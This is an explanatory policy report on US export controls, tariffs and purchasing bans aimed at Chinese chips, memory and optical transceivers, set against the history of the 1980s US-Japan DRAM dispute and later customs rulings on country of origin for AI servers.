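# US export controls and import restrictions on Chinese chips, memory and optical parts, and their effect on AI hardware supply

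## The chips in an AI server and the ways a government can restrict them

The United States restricts semiconductor trade with China in both directions. Export controls limit which chips and chipmaking machines American companies, and many foreign ones, may sell to Chinese firms. Tariffs, purchasing bans and refusals to authorise equipment limit what Chinese firms can sell to Americans. Several agencies run these measures under separate laws, which differ in whom they bind and whether they cover a Chinese chip imported inside another company's product.

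The data centres that train and run AI models are among the biggest buyers of the goods in dispute. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce, puts memory alone at 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending for 2026. An AI data centre needs many kinds of chip, and Chinese manufacturers have almost none of the world market for some and a leading position in others, so the same law can affect some parts of a server much more than others.

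### The parts and who makes them

An AI server is a computer that does most of its work on a few large processors, each of which performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates sales of these processors, tracks five designers, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States, and Huawei in China. The four American companies don't own chip factories. TSMC, a contract manufacturer (a "foundry") with its main plants in Taiwan, makes most of their processors. Huawei depends on SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, which uses older equipment.

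Hardly any Chinese AI processors seem to leave China. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. The policy debate over AI processors is therefore almost entirely about what Nvidia and its competitors may export to China.

These processors calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking chips of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and running thousands of vertical connections through the stack. They place the stack right beside the processor. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM by 2027, as much DRAM as two dozen ordinary laptops.

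Three companies sell nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of the market, Samsung had 33 percent, and Micron, the only sizable American DRAM manufacturer, had 18 percent. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), the source of these figures, lists no Chinese supplier. The manufacturers are adding capacity for the vertical connections between stacked memory chips mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis*.

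Chinese firms are trying to enter the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that brings in most HBM revenue today. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that the yield (the share of output that works) had reached only 20 to 30 percent. CXMT has a new plant in Shanghai for AI chips, including HBM, according to Counterpoint Research's *CXMT’s blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026). Huawei already ships its own HBM but does not name the source. In late November, however, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was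 producing HBM in volume yet.

An AI server also needs ordinary DRAM, separate from the HBM stacks, for the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that prepare data and direct the work of the AI processors. AI servers have lately needed far more of this DRAM. According to Counterpoint figures published in November by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM for each CPU socket, nearly three times as much as the previous generation. Data-centre builders also now install one CPU for every two AI processors, up from one for every four.

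The latest DRAM market shares, by revenue in the third quarter of 2026, are 38 percent for Samsung, 29 for SK hynix, 21 for Micron and 9 for CXMT, according to the same release. TrendForce's figures for the first three, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), are within half a percentage point of these. Its latest figure for CXMT is 9.5 percent, for the second quarter, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). A year earlier, Counterpoint Research put CXMT's share at 5 percent. These totals include HBM, of which CXMT sells almost none, so its share of ordinary DRAM must be somewhat above 9 percent. Samsung and SK hynix make most of their DRAM in South Korea, Micron makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and CXMT's main plants are in Hefei, in eastern China. CSIS estimates that less than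 2 percent of Micron's memory comes from American plants.

Servers use NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives and phones, to store data that must survive a power cut. AI servers take 48 percent of the world's supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time*. YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), based in Wuhan, is China's leading flash maker and is further along in flash than CXMT is in DRAM. It made 16 percent of the flash shipped in the third quarter of 2026, behind Samsung at 24 percent and SK hynix at 21 percent, according to Choi (2026) in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*. Its share of revenue was lower, at 13 percent, which put it fifth, because it sells mostly outside the server market and at lower prices. Its share of the flash in AI servers is therefore probably smaller than either figure. The other large makers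 are Kioxia of Japan, and Micron and SanDisk of the United States.

An AI server also contains small supporting chips. Voltage regulators lower the supply voltage to a level the processor can take, microcontrollers run the fans, and a management controller lets an operator restart the machine remotely. Manufacturers make most of these chips on mature nodes, which are older processes, usually 28 nanometres or larger. The number is a rough label for how finely a factory can draw circuits. US policy documents also call these chips legacy or foundational chips. They gain little from finer circuits, so an old factory can stay competitive for decades.

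*Running on Ice*, by the China research firm Rhodium Group, found that as of March 2023 China had 27 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for chips at 20 to 45 nanometres and about 30 percent at 50 to 180 nanometres. The share at 50 to 180 nanometres would reach 35 percent within five years if Chinese firms built every plant they had announced. These shares are a poor guide to which companies sell the chips. No Chinese company, for example, was among the ten largest sellers of microcontrollers. American firms such as Texas Instruments make mature-node chips in their own plants, but American designers without factories depend almost entirely on foreign foundries, many of them Chinese or Taiwanese.

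Chinese firms are strongest in networking parts. An optical transceiver is a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back, linking machines in a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* explains that a plain copper cable stops being practical after a metre or two at the speeds AI clusters now need, about 200 gigabits a second on each line. Thousands of processors working on one model have to exchange data many times a second, so a large cluster needs many optical links. The leading Chinese suppliers are Zhongji Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC Optical, and their main American rivals are Coherent and Lumentum. Innolight is the world's largest seller, and the United States is the biggest customer for China's photonics hardware.

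A "Chinese" part can be one made in China or one made by a Chinese company. Samsung makes flash in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian, so a good deal of the memory made in China carries a Korean brand. The Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink assemble some of their transceivers in Thailand. A measure based on the country of manufacture covers the Korean memory but not the Thai-built transceivers, while one based on company name does the opposite.

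### What each kind of measure stops

An export control restricts sales to Chinese firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system by requiring licences. Some requirements apply to specific organisations. YMTC, for example, is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled US items without a licence. Other requirements depend on how an item will be used. CXMT falls under section 744.23, which requires a licence for equipment bound for factories that make advanced chips. A company can always apply for a licence, but BIS often presumes it will refuse if the buyer is on the Entity List. Because the rules apply to the item regardless of the seller's nationality, a Dutch or Korean company may also need a US licence if its product contains enough American technology or was made with American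 equipment.

None of this forbids buying from the Chinese firm. An American laptop maker, for example, can order flash from YMTC without breaking the Entity List rules. The one exception is that export law forbids buying or using an item that the buyer knows was made or shipped in violation of the controls. BIS warned in May 2025 that buying or using Huawei's Ascend processors risked breaking this rule.

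A tariff is a tax that the importer pays at the border. It makes a Chinese chip more expensive but doesn't ban it. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after a Commerce Department investigation. In either case, customs officers normally look at what the imported article is and which country it comes from, so a Chinese memory chip in a server from Mexico counts as part of a Mexican server, and the importer of a Chinese laptop with a Micron chip in it pays the rate for Chinese laptops.

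Outright import bans are rarer. A 2019 executive order gave the Commerce Department emergency powers to forbid deals in foreign information technology, and the department has used them against Chinese hardware and software in internet-connected cars. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can also effectively block imports, because most electronic devices give off some radio energy and need its authorisation before anyone may import or sell them. The FCC withholds that authorisation from new models of equipment on its Covered List, which identifies equipment it treats as a security risk.

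A purchasing ban restricts only what the government itself buys. Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act bars federal agencies from buying certain products that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, starting in December 2027. Private cloud companies can still buy those products. Because SMIC is a foundry, the ban also covers chips it makes for designers in other countries, whatever brand the chips carry.

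The last kind of restriction is a blacklist that does not itself make any transaction illegal. The Pentagon's 1260H list names companies that the department judges to be Chinese military companies, including CXMT and YMTC. Other laws attach consequences to being listed, chiefly in Pentagon contracts, and a company's lawyers may advise against using a listed supplier even where no law forbids it.

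| Measure | Agency | Legal basis | Who must obey | Does it catch a Chinese chip inside a finished product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control (Entity List, section 744.23) | BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone, in any country, who supplies items under US jurisdiction | Normally no; it governs sales to Chinese firms |
| Tariff | US Trade Representative (301) or the president (232); customs collects | Section 301; Section 232 | The importer | Usually no, unless the order taxes components by name or value |
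| Import ban | Commerce Department | International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a 2019 executive order | Importers and sellers of the products in the rule | Yes, if the rule covers that component |
| Refusal of authorisation (Covered List) | FCC | Secure Networks Act of 2019; Secure Equipment Act of 2021 | Makers, importers and sellers of new models | Depends on the listing; it can reach a module inside another firm's device |
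| Federal purchasing ban | Each federal agency, under common procurement rules | Section 5949 | Agencies and the contractors that sell to them | Yes, for the products and chipmakers it covers |
| Blacklist with no direct ban (1260H list) | Defense Department | Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act | Nobody directly; Pentagon buyers through related laws | No |

The last column matters most in practice because chips are rarely shipped on their own. If a CXMT DRAM chip is soldered to a memory module in China and shipped to an American shop, the only restriction in the table that applies is any tariff on Chinese memory modules. If the module is instead put into a server in Mexico and the server is sold to a private cloud company, the tariff on Chinese goods normally doesn't apply either. If a federal agency wants to buy that server in 2028, Section 5949 may forbid the purchase, so the contractor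 has to know who made every memory chip in it. The export controls applied earlier, when CXMT wanted to buy the equipment that made the chip, and don't affect any of these sales.

### The reasons the government gives

Officials defend these measures on grounds of national security and the protection of domestic industry. "National security" covers at least four separate claims, and a measure that addresses one may not address another.

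One claim is that a part with a hidden function could be used for spying or sabotage, by copying data to an outsider or shutting a machine down on command. What the part could do depends on its role in the server. A transceiver handles the traffic between machines and runs its own built-in software. A memory chip holds data while the processor works on it but has no outside connection of its own. A voltage regulator handles no data, though it could cut the power. The Covered List is based mainly on this claim, and Section 5949 is based on it in part.

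Dependence on Chinese chips is a separate worry, and it applies even if every chip is trustworthy. In this account, Chinese state money pays for more factories than the market would, prices fall, competitors close, and Beijing can then threaten to withhold supply in a crisis. Rhodium Group found that American policymakers were talking about China's "coercive leverage" in legacy chips as early as 2023. It also reported that over the following three to five years China was due to add capacity for about 900,000 wafers a month at 50 to 180 nanometres, against 1.1 million for the rest of the world. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.) CSIS makes a related point about dependence on friendly suppliers, since American AI relies on two South Korean firms for much of its memory and on plants across the Pacific.

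The third claim is that American customers who buy from a chipmaker that works with the Chinese military help to pay for that work. This argument applies whatever the chip does and whoever ends up with it. It is the thinking behind the 1260H list. The law counts a company as a Chinese military company if the armed forces own or control it, or if it contributes to the defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces.

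The fourth aim is to slow China's AI by limiting what China can build for itself. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced logic and memory chips. The following month BIS restricted sales to China of AI processors and of the tools for making advanced chips. Memory matters to this aim because an AI processor is of little use without HBM. CXMT already supplies Huawei, so an etching machine that goes to CXMT could increase the number of AI processors Huawei can ship. Refusing to buy CXMT's chips serves this aim only indirectly, by reducing CXMT's revenue.

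Protecting domestic industry is the older ground for restricting imports. The companies that stand to gain include Micron in memory, Texas Instruments in mature-node chips, and Coherent and Lumentum in optics. The CHIPS Act of 2022 also set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, more than $6 billion of which went to Micron for plants in Idaho and New York. Those plants will need to sell their chips at prices that cover their costs, and cheap Chinese chips could take away their customers. Under Section 301, harm to American commerce is a sufficient reason to act. Section 232 formally requires a threat to national security, but it also requires the president to consider how foreign competition affects individual domestic industries, so a single tariff order can rest on both grounds.

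## 1985–2003: US limits on Japanese and Korean memory chips

The United States limited memory imports to protect American chipmakers long before China made much memory. In 1986 it pressed Japan into accepting minimum prices for DRAM, and in 2003 it put a heavy duty on DRAM from the South Korean company Hynix, now SK hynix. Economists have studied the Japanese case closely, partly because its results differed so much from what American negotiators intended.

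### How an antidumping duty works

Dumping means exporting a product for less than its "fair value", which is normally the price the manufacturer charges at home. If the manufacturer is selling below cost at home too, the US Commerce Department calculates fair value as the manufacturer's costs plus a profit, which in the 1980s had to be at least 8 percent. The antidumping duty is a tariff equal to the difference between the fair value and the American price.

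Suppose a company sells a DRAM chip to American customers for $2.50. In the first column below, it charges $3.00 for the same chip at home. In the second, it also charges $2.50 at home, but the chip costs $3.00 to make and sell.

| | Fair value from home price | Fair value from cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value | $3.00 | $3.00 + 8% profit = $3.24 |
| American price | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Difference | $0.50 | $0.74 |
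| Dumping margin (difference ÷ American price) | 20% | 29.6% |
| Duty on a $1 million shipment | $200,000 | $296,000 |

Under the cost method, even profitable sales can count as dumping. If the company raised its American price to $3.15 but kept selling at a loss at home, it would make 15 cents on each chip sold in America and still owe a duty of about 3 percent.

The duty takes effect only if a separate agency, the US International Trade Commission (ITC), finds that the imports have injured American producers or threaten to do so. A countervailing duty requires the same finding but offsets a foreign government's subsidy instead of a low price.

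Memory makers are unusually likely to fail a dumping test that compares prices with costs. Their engineers get more working chips out of each wafer as they gain experience, so the cost of a chip falls by about 28 percent each time total output doubles. Companies set early prices with those later savings in mind. In *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, Flamm (1993) simulated the market for 1-megabit DRAM, the leading memory chip of the late 1980s. In the version that best fitted real prices, the chip sold below its average cost for roughly the first third of its life, although no company in the model was trying to drive out a competitor. A dumping finding on DRAM is therefore weak evidence of predatory pricing.

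### The cases of 1985

Demand for computers slowed in 1985 and memory prices collapsed. The price of a 64-kilobit DRAM fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by mid-1985, according to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). The price of a 256-kilobit chip fell from $31 to $3. Japanese companies had been investing about 28 percent of their sales in new plant and equipment, compared with 16 percent for American companies. The Japanese companies' ties to large banks let them keep investing through a slump.

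Micron, then a small company in Boise, Idaho, asked for antidumping duties on Japanese 64-kilobit DRAM in June 1985. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor followed in September with a petition on EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power and can be erased and rewritten. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on larger DRAM chips without a company's petition. It found an average dumping margin of about 21 percent on the 64-kilobit chips and, provisionally, 40 percent on the larger ones. The provisional EPROM margins ranged from 22 to 188 percent.

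The evidence of injury was more mixed. The ITC voted 4–2 that Japanese 64-kilobit chips had harmed the American industry, but the dissenters pointed out that the chips' share of American consumption had fallen from 29 percent in 1983 to under 14 percent in 1985. Irwin cites a government estimate that falling demand caused three-quarters of that year's drop in American chipmakers' revenue and lost market share caused the other quarter. Japanese firms were also losing money and laying off workers.

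American DRAM production still suffered. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAM, and Mostek went bankrupt. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American companies still making it for sale to others, although IBM and AT&T continued to make it for their own use.

American chipmakers blamed Japanese protection for much of this. Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, tested this by simulating competition in 16-kilobit memory chips, an earlier generation, between 1978 and 1983. They concluded that Japanese firms could not have competed even at home without protection, but that protection left Japan worse off. These results depend on a fragile model. Flamm notes that they underestimated how quickly costs fall with experience, and that the most natural version of their model had room for only two companies, though the industry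 had many.

### The 1986 agreement

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, filed a Section 301 petition about access to the Japanese market. It never asked for antidumping duties itself, because members such as IBM bought large amounts of memory. Because of the petition, Japan faced possible Section 301 sanctions as well as duties when it settled both disputes on 30 July 1986, hours before the deadline.

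The United States suspended the cases on EPROMs and the larger DRAM chips. In return, each Japanese company accepted its own minimum price for American sales, which the Commerce Department reset every quarter based on the company's costs. Japan also agreed to monitor the prices of its exports to other countries, since American computer makers would otherwise have paid more for memory than their foreign competitors. In a secret side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years. American officials treated this as a promise, but Japanese officials denied it was one.

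Japan's trade ministry, MITI, now had to make private companies raise their prices, and the only way it knew to do this was by limiting their sales. It issued production forecasts as informal targets, delayed export licences for companies that ignored them, and in February 1987 recommended a 10 percent cut in output. Traders evaded the controls at first. Irwin repeats stories of dealers who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the United States. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, which would save the buyer more than $40,000 if the price gap was $2 a chip.

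In April 1987, after Washington decided that Japan was not complying with the 1986 US-Japan chip agreement, President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. Officials did not put the tariffs on chips. They chose products that the big Japanese chipmakers sold but that Americans could mostly buy elsewhere. They tied $135 million of the total to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to slow progress on market access. They lifted the tariffs tied to dumping by November 1987 and the rest in 1991.

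Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market reached the target a year late, rising from 8.5 percent in mid-1986 to 20.2 percent at the end of 1992. Irwin thinks MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and a larger American sales presence in Japan probably explain most of the rise.

### The shortage of 1988

Demand for computers recovered in late 1987, after Japanese companies had spent a year holding back production and, on MITI's advice, investment. A new memory plant took a year or more to build and then months to reach full output, so nobody could fill the gap quickly. According to Flamm, spot prices (prices for immediate delivery) in the United States roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988. Contract prices rose less. The 256-kilobit chip went from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, a period when its price would normally have fallen a lot. Large customers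 in Japan paid about the same as before.

The official minimum prices can't have caused this directly. Flamm reconstructed them from the companies' public filings and found that American contract prices for the 256-kilobit chip were well above the minimum from late 1987 to late 1989. That leaves three possible causes, which could have worked together: manufacturers misjudged demand, the government-guided cuts left too little capacity, and Japanese companies restricted supply to raise their profits.

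The evidence that Japanese producers coordinated to limit output is strongest for 1989. Demand was weakening, MITI had stepped back, and prices were still above the minimum, yet the big producers cut output and left capacity idle. One anonymous participant told Flamm that managers from competing companies met informally with printouts of each other's output and capacity. This is only one source, but Japanese newspapers were also writing about "coordination" among the producers.

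American chipmakers explained this by saying that Japan had sold below cost to ruin its competitors and was now profiting from it. Their lobby pointed out that Japanese companies began coordinating production cuts in 1985, before there was any agreement. Flamm rejects this explanation because of the timing. The 1985 cuts came after Japanese politicians, worried about American trade complaints, had told the companies to export less, and most American firms left DRAM after the cuts began. When three Japanese companies tried to limit output in 1981 without political pressure, two others increased theirs and the attempt failed. The agreement seems to have at least helped the companies cooperate, by giving them a reason to restrict supply and detailed data on one another.

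The same evidence gives some support to the case for keeping a domestic industry. EPROMs had minimum prices too, but American companies had never stopped making them, and their price did not jump in 1988. Flamm also simulated a worst case, a complete cartel in 1-megabit DRAM, which raised the chip's final price from $3.77 to $9.37. Buyers lost $31.5 billion over the chip's life while producers gained only $4.5 billion, so a government could reasonably spend a good deal to prevent such a cartel. But the 1986 agreement was a poor way to do it, and Flamm argued in *Mismanaged Trade* for international rules on what governments and companies may do in high-technology industries instead.

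### Who gained and who paid

Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in profit on 1-megabit DRAM alone in 1988. Irwin cites a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the agreement cost American chip buyers $1.2 billion, of which foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers $260 million.

Computer makers paid most of the cost. Chips rose from 6 percent of the value of their output in 1982 to 15 percent in 1986, and another rough calculation put the loss at one computer manufacturing job for every job saved in DRAM. The computer companies were slow to organise, but in 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed their own lobby. The two governments dropped the minimum prices when they renewed the agreement in 1991.

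Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAM brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. Micron's survival is the best evidence for the view that the agreement saved an industry, but demand would have raised prices in 1988 anyway, so it is hard to know how much credit the agreement deserves. None of the American companies that had left DRAM came back. Seven companies, including IBM, backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories in 1989, but it collapsed in January 1990 when other big buyers would not commit to purchases. Intel probably did better in microprocessors, a faster-growing and more profitable business, than it would have in memory.

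High prices also helped South Korean companies that were just entering the market and were not bound by minimum prices. By Flamm's figures, their share of 1-megabit DRAM production rose from 2 percent in 1987 to 15 percent in 1989, while Japan's fell from 99 percent in 1986 to 60 percent in 1989. Within a few years Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker.

### The Korean cases

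Micron accused the Korean companies of dumping in 1992. The Commerce Department first set a provisional dumping margin of 87 percent for Samsung, based on information from Micron. After Samsung supplied its own cost data, Commerce set the final margin at 0.74 percent. South Korea had offered to monitor its export prices and open its market further in exchange for a settlement, but Micron objected and the United States rejected the offer.

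The Hynix case was about subsidies. Hynix nearly collapsed in 2001, and its creditors kept it going by making new loans and exchanging debt for shares. In April 2002 Micron agreed to buy Hynix's DRAM business, but Hynix's board vetoed the sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Semiconductor Industry and South Korea’s Hynix Corporation*. That November Micron petitioned for countervailing duties on Hynix and Samsung.

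The Commerce Department decided that the rescue was a subsidy the Korean government had delivered through banks it controlled, Tech Monitor reported. It set a final rate of 44.71 percent for Hynix, then corrected it to 44.29 percent in the duty order of August 2003. Samsung, Korea's largest memory maker, paid no duty because its subsidies were too small to count. The European Union set a final duty of 34.8 percent on Hynix. Hynix's defenders, quoted in The Register's *US hits Hynix with 45% DRAM duty* (2003), replied that most countries prefer a rescue by creditors to a bankruptcy that breaks up the company.

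South Korea took the case to the World Trade Organization, where the main question was whether the South Korean government had directed private banks to take part. A panel ruled in 2005 that Commerce had not shown this. The appeals body overturned that ruling a few months later because the panel had judged the pieces of evidence separately rather than together. The duty stayed in place until 2008.

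By then Hynix had found ways to limit the duty's effect. The duty applied to chips from wafers processed in South Korea, wherever they were packaged, but not to chips from wafers processed elsewhere. Hynix could supply American customers from its factory in Eugene, Oregon, and sell its Korean output in other markets. From 2006 it also had a plant in Wuxi, China. Micron accused Hynix of circumventing the order, according to the Department of Commerce's later reviews.

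The duty covered memory modules containing Korean chips, but customs officers had to decide whether it applied to modules inside finished products. Cisco, the network-equipment maker, asked about removable modules on motherboards it imported for repair. Commerce exempted these modules on condition that the importer destroy any it removed.

### How a case against China would differ

A dumping case against Chinese memory would use the same cost test, and a DRAM maker would probably fail it in the next slump whether or not it was trying to drive competitors out of business. American buyers would again have reason to object. Samsung and SK hynix would be the foreign companies best placed to gain.

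But CXMT has much less power over prices than Japanese companies had. They made 82 percent of 256-kilobit DRAM in 1986, so a cut in their output affected every buyer in the world. CXMT has about 9 percent of DRAM revenue and a large market at home. A duty on its chips alone would probably do more to change who buys them than to create a shortage like the one in 1988.

Japan was also an ally that relied on American protection, and it gave way on most points. In 1985 the National Security Council opposed any trade action against it, and some Pentagon officials were happy to buy cheap Japanese parts. US security agencies are among the strongest supporters of restrictions on China. US chipmakers started the dispute with Japan, but Bown (2020) describes them as reluctant participants in the trade war with China. MITI policed Japanese companies' prices on Washington's behalf, but Beijing has little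 reason to do the same with Chinese companies.

Reliable cost data would be harder to get from Chinese companies. Japanese and Korean companies opened their accounts to American investigators, and Samsung's dumping margin fell by more than 86 percentage points when it did. The Commerce Department treats China as a non-market economy, so in dumping cases it normally estimates a Chinese company's costs from prices in a third country. In subsidy cases it can assume the worst about whatever a company or government won't disclose. High duties are therefore easier to obtain against Chinese companies, and are weaker evidence of how those companies price their chips.

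The United States did not try to stop Japan or South Korea from making memory. American equipment makers sold to Japanese factories throughout the dispute, and they opposed the 1985 Section 301 petition because those orders were keeping some of them in business. By contrast, export controls let the United States limit how much CXMT and YMTC can produce, before any of their chips are imported.

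## 2018–2021: tariffs on Chinese chips and the case of Fujian Jinhua

In August 2018 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on semiconductors from China. American importers paid the tariff, and it moved a lot of trade to other countries. In October the United States cut off Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory company, from American equipment, which stopped the company before it had sold DRAM in any quantity.

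### How a Section 301 tariff comes about

A Section 301 case begins when a company or lobby petitions the US Trade Representative, or when the Trade Representative opens one without a petition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), the Trade Representative must then ask the foreign government for talks. Meanwhile, a committee of officials from several agencies collects written comments and holds hearings. If the case does not involve a trade agreement, the Trade Representative has 12 months to decide whether the foreign practice "burdens or restricts" American commerce.

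The Trade Representative must respond if the practice breaks a trade agreement or is "unjustifiable", and may respond if it is only "unreasonable or discriminatory". The usual response is a tariff on a list of products, each identified by its code in the tariff schedule. The Trade Representative publishes a draft list, takes comments and then issues the final one. The law has no procedure for exempting a product afterwards, so for the China tariffs the Trade Representative created one that let importers request an exclusion for a narrowly defined product. The tariffs end after four years unless someone asks to continue them, which leads to a review.

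This gives the government much more freedom than an antidumping case does, because it doesn't have to calculate costs or find injury. The listed products also don't have to be the ones that caused the complaint. A 1987 list, for example, included Japanese laptops and power tools, which had not caused the complaint.

The Trade Representative opened the China case in August 2017 on President Trump's instructions. The findings, published in March 2018, were that China limited foreign ownership in many industries and used joint-venture rules and official approvals to press foreign companies into handing over know-how. It also interfered with the terms on which those companies could license their technology, directed Chinese investors towards American technology companies, and supported the theft of commercial secrets from computer networks.

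The tariffs came in four rounds. The product counts and most of the import values below are from the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Economic Impact of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs on U.S. Industries* (2023).

| List | Start | Tariff codes covered | Annual imports covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2018 | 874 | $34 billion | 25% |
| 2 | August 2018 | 292 | $16 billion | 25% |
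| 3 | September 2018 | about 5,900 | $200 billion | 10%, then 25% from May 2019 |
| 4A | September 2019 | about 3,300 | roughly $120 billion | 15%, then 7.5% from February 2020 |

Semiconductors were on List 2, as Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* notes. China retaliated with tariffs on about $100 billion of American goods but left out integrated circuits and chipmaking machines, which its factories needed. The US tariff on Chinese chips stayed at 25 percent until January 2025, when it doubled to 50 percent. A later Section 301 inquiry covered only semiconductors, and the resulting tariff will stay at zero until June 2027, according to JD Supra's *The U.S. Imposes New Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*.

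American chipmakers had asked for protection from Japanese and Korean memory, but they opposed this tariff. In a request to restore lapsed exclusions, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) argued that the tariffs gave Washington no leverage over Beijing because they harmed American chip companies, not Chinese ones. It also complained that the Trump administration had refused or ended exclusions for important types of chip. The lobby has an interest in lower tariffs, but its claim about who was harmed is plausible because of how customs officers determine a chip's origin.

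### Which country a chip comes from

Companies often make a chip in two countries. One factory builds the circuits on a wafer. Another, often in a country with cheaper labour, cuts the wafer into individual chips, attaches the metal connections, seals each chip in a protective package and tests it. The Section 301 tariff applies only to products of China, so customs officers have to decide which country counts as the chip's origin.

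Under the substantial transformation test, a product comes from the last country where work turned it into an article with a new name, character or use. Courts have been reluctant to count simple assembly as such a change, particularly when each part already had a fixed purpose.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024) applied this test to chips from 3PEAK, a Chinese chip designer. Foundries in Japan or Taiwan make the wafers, and contractors in China cut them into chips and package them. Customs decided that the chips already had their complete function when they left the foundry and that the cutting and packaging were minor work. It therefore treated the chips as products of Japan or Taiwan, which owed no Section 301 duty, even though a Chinese company had designed them and they were shipped from China.

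Conversely, a chip that an American company designs and SMIC manufactures still counts as Chinese under the rule, even if a plant in Malaysia packages it.

Customs did not always put so much weight on the wafer. In 1980 it ruled that packaging transformed a chip, because the bare chip had no use until someone attached its wires and sealed it. Officials cited that ruling for decades, in cases that often included little detail about the wafer stage. No headquarters ruling clearly favoured the wafer factory under the Section 301 tariffs until May 2020, in a case about silicon carbide transistors. Customs describes this as the same principle applied to newer technology. But an importer in 2018 had good reason to fear that a chip made in Oregon and packaged in Shanghai would count as a Chinese product and face a 25 percent tariff. Packaging was a large part of what American chip companies did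 in China, so some of them may have paid the tariff on their own chips.

### A worked example: the same chips, loose and in a server

Suppose a company builds a $10,000 server that contains $400 worth of Chinese memory chips. The ordinary tariff on both chips and servers is zero, so the only duty in this example is the 25 percent Section 301 tariff on Chinese goods.

| How the chips reach the United States | Origin of the imported article | Value taxed | Duty |
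|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, for a server factory in Texas | China | $400 | $100 |
| In a server assembled in Mexico around Taiwanese computing units | Taiwan | $0 | $0 |
| In a server assembled in Mexico around Chinese computing units | China | $10,000 | $2,500 |

The second row follows a real case. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) concerns an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 18 "compute trays", each with four AI processors. Workers in Mexico install the trays, fill the cooling system, add power and networking equipment and connect the cables, using parts from China, Taiwan and Vietnam. Customs ruled that the trays gave the rack its character and that the work in Mexico did not transform them. The whole rack therefore counted as a product of Taiwan, despite the Chinese parts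 inside it.

For a server to count as Mexican, a company would have to do more of the manufacturing in Mexico than final assembly, for instance by building the computing units from separate components.

The third row assumes that servers of this type are on one of the 25 percent lists and that customs treats the Chinese units as it treated the Taiwanese ones. This case resembles the one in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Modification of NY N299096; country of origin of electric motors from Mexico* (2018), which concerned a small motor for car door locks. Workers in Mexico assembled the motor from three Chinese subassemblies. Its country of origin was Mexico under the labelling rules but China under the tariff rules, so the importer had to pay the 25 percent tariff.

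A tariff on components can therefore push assembly out of the country that imposes it. The factory in Texas pays $100 more per server than a competitor in Mexico using the same memory, or $5 million a year at 50,000 servers. The Texas factory can avoid the duty by buying Korean or American memory, as supporters of the tariff want, but if that memory costs more, the factory is still at a disadvantage. Rhodium Group notes that because most Chinese chips arrive inside other components, a duty on the bare chip gives American companies little reason to stop using them.

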